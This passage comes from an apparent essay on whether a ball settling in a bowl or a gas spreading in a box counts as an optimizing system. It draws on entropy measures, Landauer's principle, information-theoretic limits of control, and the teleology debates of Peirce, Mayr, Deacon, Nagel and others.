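Occam's razor can also support Flint's critics. In the Ehrenfest model, the chances for the next number of molecules on the left depend only on the present number, so that number is the simplest description that predicts how the 100-molecule gas evens out. With equal weight for each number, the gas scores 2.3 bits. The shortest description of a particular state and the simplest description of the whole process therefore lead to different verdicts. But someone who accepts the one-number description still has to choose the weights, and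 could weight each number by how many arrangements produce it, which brings the score back to 0.05 bits.

The reader who proposed Occam's razor expected some dependence on the observer to remain. By analogy with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the reader hoped that observers with different models might at least agree to within a fixed factor, but suspected that this was impossible.

Daniel C separately argues that entropy ought to be objective. His example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules to one side of a room by opening and closing a small door. Because physics is reversible, the demon's memory has to keep a record of where the molecules came from. How much more sorting it can do depends on how much free memory it has left, whatever an outsider believes about it. This is a good reason to want an objective measure of what a system can still do, but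 the amount of free memory doesn't determine whether "evenly spread" is a small target.

### The same description for both

The remaining option is to accept that a target's size depends on how we describe the system. The table shows each example's score when we give every macroscopic value equal weight and when we count microstates.

| Target | Macroscopic values | Microstates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 molecules, 40 to 60 on the left | 2.3 bits | 0.05 bits |
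| 10²² molecules, within ten standard deviations of even | 33 bits | Practically 0 |
| Ball within 0.1 mm of the centre of the bowl | 20 bits | Practically 0 |
| Metal bar at an even temperature, in ten pieces | 42 bits | Practically 0 |
| Satellite within 10 m of the ground, by height | 17 bits | Practically 0 |

In each column, the ball and a real container of gas get the same verdict. Flint gets different verdicts for the ball and the universe because he describes them differently. He describes the ball macroscopically, so its basin is all the places in the valley where someone could put it. For the universe, he counts every arrangement of its particles. If he had described the universe by how evenly its matter is spread, its target would have been tiny. If he had counted every arrangement of the particles in the valley, the ball's target would have included nearly all of them.

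Even if different systems call for different descriptions, depending on what people care about, a scent spreading through a room is at least as good a case of optimization as marbles settling in a bowl. Someone who puts a bowl of marbles on a shelf cares where the marbles end up, not what the bowl's molecules do. Someone who opens a bottle of scent in the corner of a room likewise cares how evenly it spreads, not which molecule goes where.

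So the size of the target alone can't justify counting the ball as optimizing but not the gas. Justifying that distinction requires a reason to measure only the ball's states and ignore the heat it gives off. The most natural candidate is that the ball's entropy falls while the gas's rises.

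## Excluding processes that increase entropy

The ball's motion becomes more orderly as it settles, but the total entropy of the ball, bowl and air rises, just as the entropy of a spreading gas does. Anyone who wants to exclude passive processes because of their entropy therefore has to decide what to measure. They could require that total entropy doesn't rise, or only that the variables used to describe the system end up in a narrower range of values. They could also require either a power source outside the system or a flow of energy that keeps the system away from equilibrium.

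The table shows which of five examples still count as optimizing under each rule. The builders are Flint's team in their sealed chamber. The robot runs on a battery and carries a vase to a shelf. The candle burns in a still room, where its flame returns to its usual shape after a gentle puff.

| | Total entropy must not rise | Described variables must narrow | Power must come from outside | Energy flow must prevent equilibrium |
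|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gas in a box | No | No, if we track every molecule | No | No |
| Builders in a sealed chamber | No | Yes | No | Yes, while supplies last |
| Robot with a battery | No | Yes | No | Yes, while the battery lasts |
| Candle flame | No | Yes | Partly: the air does, the wax doesn't | Yes, while the wax lasts |

### A mushroom in a sealed box

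One reader of Flint's essay argued that no isolated physical system fits his definition. Entropy always tends to increase, so if we count microstates, the target is never smaller than the set of states the system started in. A growing tree isn't a counterexample, because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so it isn't isolated. The reader therefore suggested a mushroom, which needs no light and will grow from spores sealed in a box with soil and air. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, it is hard to see why a growing mushroom wouldn't be, yet the contents of the box have far more possible arrangements at the end than at the beginning.

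Most of that increase comes from the gas and heat that the fungus gives off as it digests its food. Burning a single gram of sugar raises total entropy by more than 5 × 10²⁴ bits, over a million times as much as the ball's fall. The builders also add far more entropy than the ball. Even at rest, an adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, which adds about 10,000 times as much entropy every second as the ball adds in its whole descent. A candle gives off about 80 watts, so the amount of entropy produced doesn't distinguish people from candles either.

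Flint dismissed the rotting leaf and the cooling rock because they are examples of rising entropy. Another reader replied that the ball and the billiard table are too, because their motion ends up as heat.

Excluding every process that raises total entropy leaves almost nothing but motion that never settles, such as a ball rolling without friction. One idealized exception is the slow compression of a gas at constant temperature, which Bennett notes can pass the gas's entropy to the surroundings without increasing the total. The gas ends up in a smaller space, as an optimizing system should. But the total stays exactly constant only if the compression takes forever, so no real process that converges on a target meets this criterion.

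### Counting only what the description includes

A narrower rule applies only to the variables in the description, much as Daniel C's measure does. It counts the ball's settling as optimization but excludes the gas's spreading, because locating each molecule takes 1 more bit of information after it spreads from half a box to the whole box.

But the rule no longer excludes the gas if we describe it by the share of molecules on the left. A defender of the rule could insist on tracking every molecule of the thing that changes, but then we also have to track the molecules of the ball, which friction warms. If 1% of the heat goes into the ball, its molecules gain about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits of entropy, far more than the roughly 20 bits by which its position narrows. The ball's entropy is lower than at the start only after it has cooled back to room temperature, so the rule would exclude the ball when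 it came to rest and stop excluding it later, while it lay still.

Tracking the molecules also makes the rule classify ordinary physical changes differently depending on their direction. Water vapour that condenses on a cold window counts as optimizing because its molecules gather into drops, but a puddle that evaporates doesn't, even though both are moving toward equilibrium with their surroundings.

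The rule also excludes some processes that people design for a purpose. A casino's shuffling machine takes a new deck in a known order and leaves it in any of 52! possible orders. This adds about 226 bits of uncertainty, which is what the machine is designed to do. Requiring the described variables to narrow therefore picks out processes that create order, which isn't always the goal.

### Batteries and heights

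Flint's two refinements, an assumed outside power source and a time limit T, address a different problem. All his examples run down if they are sealed in a chamber for long enough. He points out that people say a thermostat keeps a house at the right temperature without adding that the house and thermostat will eventually decay into gas.

The time limit excludes none of the five examples, because each can reach its target before a suitable T. The ball needs seconds, the candle flame recovers almost at once, and the builders may need months. The assumption of outside power doesn't exclude anything either, unless we make it a requirement.

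A reply to the mushroom argument made a similar proposal, adding an entropy sink (somewhere for the entropy to go) to Flint's requirement of an outside power source. A system that narrows its state by X bits would then have to send at least X bits of entropy to the sink. The ball easily meets this condition because it releases far more entropy than its position loses, so only the need for a power source could exclude it.

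Taken literally, a requirement for outside power has strange results. A robot would optimize when plugged into the wall but not when running on its battery. A gas stove's flame would qualify more clearly than a candle's, because the stove's fuel comes through a pipe. The builders would not qualify, because Flint sealed their power source in with them. The obvious remedy is to count stored energy as well.

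But a ball on the rim of a bowl also stores energy, roughly a millionth of what a fresh AA battery holds. Electricity companies store energy by pumping water uphill, and a grandfather clock runs on a falling weight. In *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) analyse a device that uses the random jostling of molecules to raise a microscopic bead in a laser trap. They measure its output as the free energy (energy available to do work) stored in the bead's height. So there is no difference in principle between a raised ball and a charged battery.

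The robot can use its charge to go uphill or to move the vase to a different shelf, while the ball on its own can only turn its height into motion and then heat. But the robot eventually needs recharging, whereas the ball can recover from any number of disturbances because anyone who lifts it away from the bottom gives it the energy to roll back.

### Flames and convection cells

A stricter rule requires a continuing flow of usable energy that keeps the system far from equilibrium. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that surroundings at a uniform temperature can supply only heat, which is already degraded, while an outside force can do mechanical or chemical work, which supplies energy the system can use. Its examples of systems driven from outside include a Petri dish that someone regularly shakes, a primordial puddle occasionally struck by lightning, and the Earth,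 which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space.

Heylighen's definition of a goal has a condition of this kind, which excludes both the ball and the gas, but a candle flame meets it. The flame melts wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the burning vapour melts more wax. Hot gases rise and fresh air flows in below them. The flame bends in a gentle puff and then recovers, while a hard puff extinguishes it, taking it out of its basin of attraction.

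Convection cells also qualify. Heat applied from below at first passes through a shallow layer of liquid without visible movement. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and the top, warm liquid rises in some places and cool liquid sinks in others, in a regular pattern. For water at room temperature between plates 5 mm apart, a difference of about 1 °C is enough. If someone stirs the water, the cells form again afterward, though perhaps in different places.

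The rule also has a problem with houses. A flame goes out when its fuel runs out, but a finished house stands without any power. If the target itself must depend on a flow of energy, the rule includes the flame but excludes the house. If only the process of reaching the target must depend on one, the rule includes a ball in a bowl on top of a running washing machine, because the vibration keeps supplying mechanical energy and the ball jitters around the bottom instead of coming to rest. Few people who don't count a ball in a stationary bowl as optimization would count this one because of the vibration.

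Terrence Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas have a stricter thermodynamic criterion, under which linked processes must keep one another from running down.

### Landauer's principle

All these rules treat dissipation as a sign that a process isn't optimizing, but a computer has to get rid of entropy for the same reason a ball does.

Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and its surroundings can be in any of W microstates. Together they have 2W possible states. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before. Since reversible physics never merges two states into one, the 2W starting states must lead to 2W different end states. The cell holds 0 in all of them, so the surroundings must now have at least 2W possible microstates. Going from W to 2W microstates adds one bit to their entropy, the minimum increase set by Landauer's principle.

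Jacobs's *Deriving Landauer's erasure principle from statistical mechanics* describes erasure as moving the memory's different states into the environment, where nobody can access them. Landauer's principle applies to any physical process that brings many states of one part of the world, such as a memory cell or a ball, to a single state.

People usually state Landauer's principle in terms of heat. Erasing a random bit at 300 K releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Three types of Landauer's erasure principle* (2020) bases the principle on Liouville's theorem instead of thermodynamics, and recovers the original version when the environment ends in thermal equilibrium. Bennett points out that the exported entropy needn't take the form of heat. It could, for example, take the form of a more disordered arrangement of particles in the surroundings.

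A process can export entropy without increasing the total. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (2013) shows that an infinitely slow erasure can raise the entropy of the surroundings by exactly as much as it lowers that of the memory. Bennett adds that this works only for random data. If the computer erases a bit whose value was already known, the memory's entropy doesn't fall, so the total rises. Real devices add much more entropy to their surroundings than the minimum, according to Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025).

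Measuring dissipation would not distinguish Flint's program for finding √2 from the ball settling in the bowl. If the program starts from any of a million equally likely estimates and always ends at √2, it narrows the estimate by about 20 bits, as the bowl does with the ball's position, so it must export at least 20 bits of entropy. If it runs for half a millisecond on a laptop that draws 20 watts, the laptop gives off 0.01 joules of heat. That is about as much as the ball gives off, and it exceeds the minimum for 20 bits by the same enormous factor.

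A programmer could avoid this export by having the computer keep enough of a record to run the calculation backwards. Bennett says such a program needn't take much more time or memory than the ordinary version. But then the starting estimate can still be recovered from the computer's memory, just as the ball's starting place can in principle be recovered from the molecules of the bowl and air. Whether or not the computer keeps this record, a rule against dissipation can't separate it from the ball.

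### What a controller needs to know

A more promising approach is to ask whether the system uses information about its own state to reach the target. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* makes this question precise with a result comparing two kinds of controller. An open-loop, or blind, controller acts without measuring the state of the thing it controls, while a closed-loop, or feedback, controller measures that state first and acts accordingly.

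Let X be the state before the controller acts, X' the state afterwards, and C the action. H is the entropy of each, in bits, and I(X;C) is the mutual information, which measures how much the action reveals about the starting state. For a blind controller this is 0. Let B be the largest fall in entropy that any blind action could achieve, from any range of starting states. The bound is

H(X) − H(X') ≤ B + I(X;C)

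So each bit of information lets a controller reduce entropy by at most one bit more than the best blind control.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove this by sorting the possible starting states into groups according to the action the controller will take. Knowing which group the state is in reduces the uncertainty about it by I(X;C) bits on average. Within a group, the controller does the same thing to every state, as a blind controller would, so it can remove at most another B bits. Recombining the groups can't reduce the uncertainty further.

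A switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't remove any entropy, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown. With a perfect sensor, it flips the switch only when it is on, and removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller gets only 0.53 bits of information and removes only 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the controller could also force the switch off from either position, it would need no information to remove the full bit. Touchette and Lloyd note that dissipative actions, which can bring different starting states together, can in general reduce entropy without information.

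Friction acts on the ball in this way. Touchette and Lloyd use the hand brake as an example of blind control because it works without measuring anything, and friction slows the ball without anyone having to apply it. *Proof Explained*, a post about the theorem, gives a similar example in which every string of five binary digits turns into 00000 whatever the controller does. The fall in entropy comes entirely from the environment, though someone who saw only the result might credit a clever controller.

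The same post shows how the bound can reveal that a controller uses information. In one game, a computer picks a random five-digit binary string and the player enters a guess. A correct guess changes the string to 00000, and a wrong one leaves it as it was. A blind player can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit. A player who sees the first four digits, and always guesses 1 for the last, reduces it by 2.17 bits. Anyone watching only the strings could work out that this player had at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually had 4 bits, so the bound may greatly underestimate how much information a controller uses.

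### The bowl turned upside down

The ball needs no information because the bottom of the bowl is stable. If someone turns the bowl over and tries to balance the ball on top, any small error grows. For such cases, Leighton and colleagues cite an older result, the Data Rate Theorem, by which a controller must receive information faster than the errors grow. For the 10 g ball and an upturned bowl of the same shape, that threshold is about 19.5 bits a second.

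Their own result also covers systems with random motion. The information rate must be at least the rate at which the system's entropy would start to rise if the controller stopped. For a switch that flips at random at a rate γ, keeping it in one position for a fraction ρ of the time needs at least

(2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

per unit of time, in natural units of about 1.44 bits each.

Each molecule in the Ehrenfest model is a switch of this kind, since it is either on the left or on the right. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and on average one of them changes sides every second. Keeping 90% of them on the left would need at least 2.5 bits a second. The formula gives 0 for an even split, where ρ is one half, and the gas reaches and maintains that split without anyone observing the molecules.

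### A thermostat and a heater

An ideal thermostat needs information to reduce entropy. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a proportional controller, which measures how far a system is from its target and applies a correction of that size. Suppose a room's temperature could be anywhere within a 16 °C range, and the sensor detects which 1 °C band it is in. The controller then heats or cools the room to within half a degree of the target. It gathers 4 bits of information and removes 4 bits of entropy. A blind controller that always added the same amount of heat would shift the whole range up without narrowing it.

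Real rooms leak heat, which makes them more like the bowl. If a room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside, a 1,000-watt heater left on all day will bring it to 10 °C above the outdoor temperature without a sensor, however warm it was at first. But if the outdoor temperature rises from 5 °C to 10 °C, the room goes from 15 °C to 20 °C, while a thermostat with a powerful enough heater could keep it at 20 °C on both days. Likewise, if someone tilts the bowl, the ball settles in a new place, but a robot with a camera could return it to a mark on the steel.

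The leaky room also shows a weakness in the bound. If it is a steady 5 °C outside, someone could remove nearly all the uncertainty about the room's temperature by turning off the heating and opening the windows. This blind action makes B so large that the bound no longer proves that a thermostat needs information to keep the room at 20 °C. Entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, not whether they are the right ones. The shuffling machine shows the same weakness when the goal is to increase entropy. Leighton and colleagues describe a case where the target is a wider spread than the system would have on its own, and the best controller needs no information.

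A critic could also say that the bowl uses information, since it pushes the ball left when the ball is on the right, and right when the ball is on the left. If we treat the push as the action C, it carries a lot of information about the ball's position. The theorem allows this, because whoever applies it chooses where to divide controller from system. Flint tried to define optimization without that division, so adopting an information criterion means giving up part of what made his definition attractive.

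One way to tell whether a system is optimizing is to ask whether it can act on wrong information. If someone holds a hot mug of tea next to a thermostat, it turns off the heating in a cold room, because it responds to the state of its sensor, which can differ from the state of the room. Similarly, the builders could misread a tape measure, and the √2 program could misread its stored estimate. The slope of a bowl pushes the ball directly, without using any information about the ball's position that could be wrong. A spreading gas also has nothing to misread, and a candle flame responds directly to the air and fuel around it.

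Trees also pass this test, since a seedling will bend towards a dim blue lamp that gives it too little light to grow. Flint is right, though, that no separate part of a tree does the optimizing.

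## End states reached by physical law alone

Philosophers and biologists considered the ball and the gas long before anyone connected them with artificial intelligence. They were arguing about teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, and needed a name for processes that reliably end in the same state without pursuing it. Charles Sanders Peirce and Ernst Mayr each proposed one, and Terrence Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas jointly proposed another. All of them put the ball and the gas in the same class, but they disagree about how far the processes in that class are from having goals.

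### Peirce's "finious" processes

Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, noticed in about 1898 that some physical processes move in one direction, toward a final state, and don't reverse. Physicists attribute both features to chance among trillions of molecules. Peirce suspected that "teleological" was too strong a word for these processes, so he suggested "finious".

Peirce still saw a weak form of final causation in these processes. For Aristotle, an efficient cause starts a change, as a push does, and a final cause is the end the change is for. Peirce wrote in 1902 that final causation brings about a general kind of result without fixing the route, so if one route is blocked, another will, within limits, lead to the same result. Menno Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, gives the example of someone who wants an apple pie, for whom many particular pies would do. A final cause in this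 sense is a kind of outcome, so it doesn't have to act backward in time.

A spreading gas can end up in any of an enormous number of nearly even arrangements, and it can reach each one by many different sequences of moves. In classical mechanics, someone who knew every molecule's position and velocity could calculate where each one would go. Hulswit therefore goes too far in arguing that the forces on the molecules aren't enough to predict the result and that we also need statistical laws. But the calculation would cover only one starting arrangement, while the statistical explanation accounts for why nearly every other one also leads to an even spread.

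The ball in the bowl is also finious. Friction shrinks its swings towards nothing and makes the process irreversible, and a ball pushed off course still reaches the bottom by another path. A ball without friction is mechanical in Peirce's sense. Its later positions depend entirely on how it started, and anyone who knows the laws can work out its earlier states from its present one. Peirce's 1902 account is therefore close to Flint's definition, including the clause about perturbations, and both include the ball with friction but exclude the one without it.

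Hulswit adds that a final cause has an inherent drive to realize itself. He disagrees with T. L. Short, another Peirce scholar, who had treated the statistical laws as tautologies, true by mathematics alone. Judging by the urn models, neither seems quite right. The Monkey urn has the same possible arrangements as the Ehrenfest model but no tendency towards an even split, so mathematics alone can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the explanation is the rule of motion, which gives no molecule a drive towards the emptier side.

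On Hulswit's reading, Peirce thought that every process is teleological to some degree. Even gravity could count as a final cause, since it destines things to approach the centre of the Earth. A ball settling in a bowl would then be a faint version of purposeful action. However, *Irreversibility and Evolution in Peirce's Cosmology*, a 1997 dissertation, finds two models in Peirce's work. One rests on the law of large numbers, by which averages over many chance events become predictable, and gives only a weak tendency towards an end. The other rests on a law of habit and resembles deliberate goal-seeking. According to the dissertation, Peirce never distinguished the two models, and they are in tension. If so, a gas reaching equilibrium may differ in kind, rather than degree, from a person pursuing a goal.

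### Mayr's rocks and programs

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wanted biologists to be able to speak of goals without extending that language to physics. In a 1974 essay, he called a process "teleomatic" if it reaches its end state through natural law alone, and "teleonomic" if a program makes it goal-directed. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) summarizes the essay and gives its examples. Teleomatic processes include a red-hot iron bar cooling to air temperature and a rock falling to the ground, while teleonomic ones include a fertilized egg growing into an adult and a beaver building a dam.

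A teleomatic process stops when it has used up some potential, as when hot iron cools, or when it meets an obstacle, as when a falling rock hits the ground. A ball settling in a bowl stops for both reasons.

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, objects to philosophers who apply the word "teleological" to anything that keeps heading for an end point under varying conditions. By that definition, he says, a river is teleological because it flows into the ocean. The definition he rejects is nearly Flint's, and Flint's critics made the same complaint using leaves and toasters as examples. Mayr separates end points from goals. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but stopping isn't its goal. He mentions Peirce's finious processes and regards most of them as teleomatic, so he and Peirce largely agree on which processes belong together, but Mayr denies that they have any finality.

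In 1974 Mayr used the word "program" very broadly. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, quotes his suggestion that the simplest program is perhaps the weight inside a loaded die. But gravity and friction bring a loaded die to rest with its heavy side down, just as they bring a ball to rest at the bottom of a bowl. If the weight is a program, then so is the curve of a bowl that a potter shaped to make marbles roll to the middle.

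Mayr later withdrew the suggestion and said that human artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic systems. This excludes the die and the bowl, but also thermostats and chess computers. Vitale finds the result paradoxical, because Mayr took the idea of a program from computers, which are artefacts. Mayr also insists that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition and that the biologist's programs are strictly equivalent to the information theorist's, so he has no clear reason to exclude a computer running one.

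### Hulswit's objections

Hulswit thinks Mayr's two classes, teleomatic and teleonomic processes, don't really differ. Mayr says teleomatic processes reach their ends automatically, but teleonomic processes, which follow a program, are just as automatic. Mayr himself describes teleonomic processes as strictly causal and mechanistic.

Hulswit also points out that whether an obstacle is external depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The bowl is external to the ball, but it is part of Flint's system of ball and bowl.

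An athlete who runs a race flat out also uses up a potential, so exhausting a potential isn't enough to make a process teleomatic. Mayr could tighten the criterion by requiring that the end state be the exhaustion of the potential itself. That would include the cooling iron, which reaches its end state only when no temperature difference is left, and exclude the race, which a runner can finish with energy to spare.

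Mayr defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end. Hulswit says that without the words "coded or prearranged information", a law of nature fits the definition too, since gravity also controls a process and leads it towards an end. But those words make the difference, because gravity is the same for every stone, while a beaver's genes differ from an oak's. Mayr says much the same about uranium, since every piece of it decays by the same law. Hulswit's complaint that the meaning of "coded or prearranged information" isn't obvious is stronger.

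Mayr's defence against the philosopher Eve-Marie Engels is weaker. Engels argued that if predictability is the mark of a program, a dropped stone is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that a stone that kills someone in the mountains would then be programmed to kill. But the two outcomes differ, because stones dropped from many different places all reach the ground, while very few of them would hit that person.

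A dispute about evolution produced a more useful test. The biologist Francisco Ayala called evolution teleological because it tends to improve reproductive fitness. Mayr objected that extinction would then be the goal of every evolutionary line, since 99.9% of them have died out. Hulswit, following Short, answers that a final cause has to explain the process that leads to it, and extinction doesn't explain how any line evolved. The same test would rule out starvation as the goal of Chantiel's starving animal, since starvation doesn't explain why the animal looks for food. But it doesn't rule out an even spread as the goal of the gas, because the enormous number of even arrangements is a large part of why the gas spreads.

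### Stirring the coffee

Sugar in a cup of coffee spreads out by itself, as a gas does, and stirring just speeds this up. Yet *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) treats only the stirring as end-directed.

They call the spreading a terminal process, which runs by itself until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum set by outside conditions. Their other examples include two magnets pulling each other together and frozen food thawing on a table. The ball and the gas clearly fit this definition, since the ball reaches its lowest energy and the gas reaches its highest entropy.

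A target-directed process does work that changes what would otherwise have happened, and the work benefits some recipient. Someone who puts up an umbrella changes where the rain goes and stays dry. Sugar at the bottom of a cup with no currents would take weeks to spread evenly, and stirring speeds this up for a drinker who wants it mixed now. Chewing also breaks food up and speeds digestion.

Unlike the rules based on entropy, this criterion can accept a casino's shuffling machine as serving an end.

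The coffee example also shows that we can't determine from a process's end state whether the process is end-directed. The drinker wants evenly sweet coffee, but the sugar would eventually spread evenly without stirring. Under Flint's definition, the cup of coffee would count as an optimizing system whether or not anyone stirred it.

### Two processes that stop each other in time

Deacon and García-Valdecasas are stricter than those who require only a continuing flow of energy. Convection cells keep their pattern while heat flows through them, but they carry the heat away, which reduces the temperature difference that sustains them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call such self-organizing processes terminal. A candle flame is presumably terminal too, because it burns the wax it depends on.

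Living things depend on processes like these but don't run down immediately. To show how that might be possible, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe the autogen, a hypothetical assembly of molecules modeled on a simple virus. It combines two processes that would each stop if left alone.

In one example, two catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction without being used up) produce each other. Molecule A helps turn raw materials into B, and B helps turn raw materials into A, so both multiply faster and faster. Eventually the raw materials run short, or the molecules drift too far apart to catalyze each other's production.

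The other process builds a shell like the protein coat of a virus. The shell's molecules fit together in a regular pattern, much as they do in a growing crystal. But growth removes these molecules from the surrounding liquid, so it slows and may stop before the shell closes.

If the catalysts' reactions also produce shell molecules as a by-product, these replace the ones that the growing shell removes, so shells form most easily where the catalysts are most active and tend to close around them. A closed shell keeps the catalysts together. It also cuts them off from the raw materials outside, which stops the reactions before they use up all the raw materials. If the shell breaks where there are fresh raw materials, the reactions start again and a new shell forms. If the pieces scatter widely enough, one autogen may become two.

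A closed autogen does almost nothing. It resembles a ball that has stopped in a dent partway down a bowl, since it could go further if released. However, the autogen's own reactions make the shell that stops them and can remake it after damage, whereas the ball did not make the dent and cannot repair the bowl.

### The three schemes compared

None of these writers discusses all four cases in the table, so some of the entries apply their definitions to new cases.

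| | Peirce's final causation | Teleomatic or teleonomic? | Terminal or target-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Weak (finious) | Teleomatic | Terminal |
| Gas in a box | Weak (finious) | Teleomatic | Terminal |
| Thermostat | Stronger: it serves its owner's purpose | Teleonomic in 1974, only an analogue by 1992 | Target-directed only as its owner's tool |
| Tree | Stronger: it reaches one general form by many routes | Teleonomic | Target-directed |

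García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, requires a teleological system to be an individual that can act on its own behalf and for a beneficiary. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept that a thermostat's behaviour is directed towards the set temperature, but the warmth benefits the people in the house, not the thermostat. Flint's program for computing √2 gains nothing from its answer either, so this requirement would exclude a standard example of optimization along with the ball.

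### Defining "program"

Each scheme that excludes the ball relies on a word that may already assume a goal. Mayr calls a process teleonomic if it owes its goal-directedness to a program, and he defines a program as information that leads a process "toward a goal". We would need to know which processes have goals before we could apply these definitions. Mayr also says that we infer that a biological program exists from the behaviour it controls, so in practice we would have to recognize the goal-directed behaviour first.

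Mayr expected this objection and replied, in a 1974 passage that Vitale quotes, that a program, however we define it, is material and exists before the process starts. This shows that a program can be an ordinary cause, but it doesn't define one. The curve of the bowl is also material and exists before anyone releases the ball. The curve is even specific to that bowl, unlike the decay of uranium.

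We could avoid the circle by defining a program, without mentioning goals, as a part of a system that other parts read and that would lead the system to a different end if rewritten. This definition includes DNA and a thermostat's setting and excludes the bowl, which nothing reads. But it also includes Chantiel's welcome-message program, so a program in this sense can lead to an end that nobody would call a goal.

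### Defining "work" and "benefit"

Physicists define work as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, a definition that doesn't involve goals. By that definition, gravity does work on the ball whenever it rolls downhill. Deacon and García-Valdecasas say that no work pulls or pushes things towards a terminal state, so they must mean something narrower, such as work against what would otherwise happen.

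A stretched spring can lift a ball 10 cm off the floor as it contracts, doing the same work against gravity as a hand would. If someone pulls the ball down and lets go, the spring lifts it again. Deacon and García-Valdecasas give lifting an object off the floor as an example of target-directed activity, but they surely wouldn't include the spring. They could say that the spring is part of what would happen anyway and the hand isn't. But if the reason is that only the hand has a purpose, then "work" already depends on the goal it was meant to explain.

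Only "benefit" is then left to distinguish the hand from the spring. In the autogen, it seems to mean that the reactions help preserve the arrangement that produces them. We can check that without mentioning goals, but aluminium appears to meet the same condition. Bare aluminium reacts with air to form a thin layer of oxide, which seals the surface and stops the reaction with nearly all the metal intact. If scratched, the layer re-forms almost at once and protects the metal underneath.

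Deacon and García-Valdecasas can still exclude the aluminium, because they require two self-organizing processes that each supply what the other needs. Aluminium has only one reaction, which uses up a little metal with every repair and does not replace it. But the requirement of mutual support is then enough to exclude the aluminium, so the word "benefit" adds nothing.

They may mean more by it, since they say the autogen's target has intrinsic value for the autogen. García-Valdecasas holds that chemical reactions outside life are never better or worse, and Bedau also appeals to value. But if no such reaction is better or worse, it isn't obvious why lasting longer should be good for two reactions that keep each other going. Without a reason to think it is, calling the result a benefit assumes that things can already go well or badly for the autogen.

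## The marble in the bowl in the theory of goal-directed systems

Deacon and García-Valdecasas define goals partly in terms of benefit. In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers hoped to define them without referring to benefit or minds, by describing only how goal-directed systems behave. But a marble in a bowl behaves in much the same way, and philosophers spent decades looking for a condition that would exclude it.

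### Torpedoes, clocks and thrown stones

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified the behaviour of animals and machines by comparing what goes into them with what comes out, without looking inside. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, in which the energy comes straight from outside. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as a torpedo hitting a ship. A clock is designed for a purpose, but it isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands don't move towards any final condition.

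Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, meaning that the object's remaining distance from its goal governs what it does next. A torpedo that turns when its target ship turns is teleological. A snake striking at a frog may not be, because it moves too fast to adjust its course by sight.

A marble in a bowl may count as active, even though someone lifts it and gravity does the rest. Rosenblueth and colleagues allow an active object to store energy it received earlier, and a raised marble stores energy as a charged battery does. Requiring feedback doesn't clearly exclude the marble either, if we go by behaviour alone. In a bowl where the marble's energy grows with the square of its distance from the centre, the push towards the centre is proportional to that distance, so this "error" governs the marble's motion.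 Unlike the marble, the torpedo has a part that detects the error, but we can find that part only by looking inside.

By 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener seemed content to count very simple things as goal-directed. Matthew Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024) that their examples at that time included a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass.

### Persistence and plasticity

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel developed the best-known version of this approach in books published in 1961 and 1979. He used two tests. A system is plastic with respect to some state if it can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state.

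His main example is the share of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. Suppose an animal has 5 litres of blood, including 4.5 litres of water, and then drinks enough to add half a litre. The share of water rises to 90.9%, and it would stay there if nothing else changed. But the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly until the share is back to 90%. If the animal sweats, both adjust in the opposite direction. The biology is simplified, and the figure of 90% fits blood plasma better than whole blood.

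Nagel also gave a more formal version, which Tugby reconstructs. We list the parts of the system that affect the goal state, then change one of them enough that the system would leave that state if the others stayed the same. Nagel calls this a primary variation. The system is goal-directed if its parts then change in a way that returns the system to the goal state. The wider the range of primary variations it can compensate for, the more goal-directed it is.

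Nagel's concept of plasticity is close to Flint's basin of attraction, and his concept of persistence is close to Flint's clause about perturbations, so Kosoy's complaint that the clause is redundant also applies to Nagel. Lee and McShea (2020) note in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* that persistence can be understood as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point, which is nearly the same as plasticity.

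### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl is plastic because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent because it comes back after a push. A pendulum swinging in air is also plastic and persistent, since it ends up hanging straight down even if gusts of wind deflect it. Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls systems that tend towards a steady or resting state equilibrium systems. Some of these systems, including the one that controls the water in the blood, have goals, but many don't. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes the ones without goals and keeps the rest.

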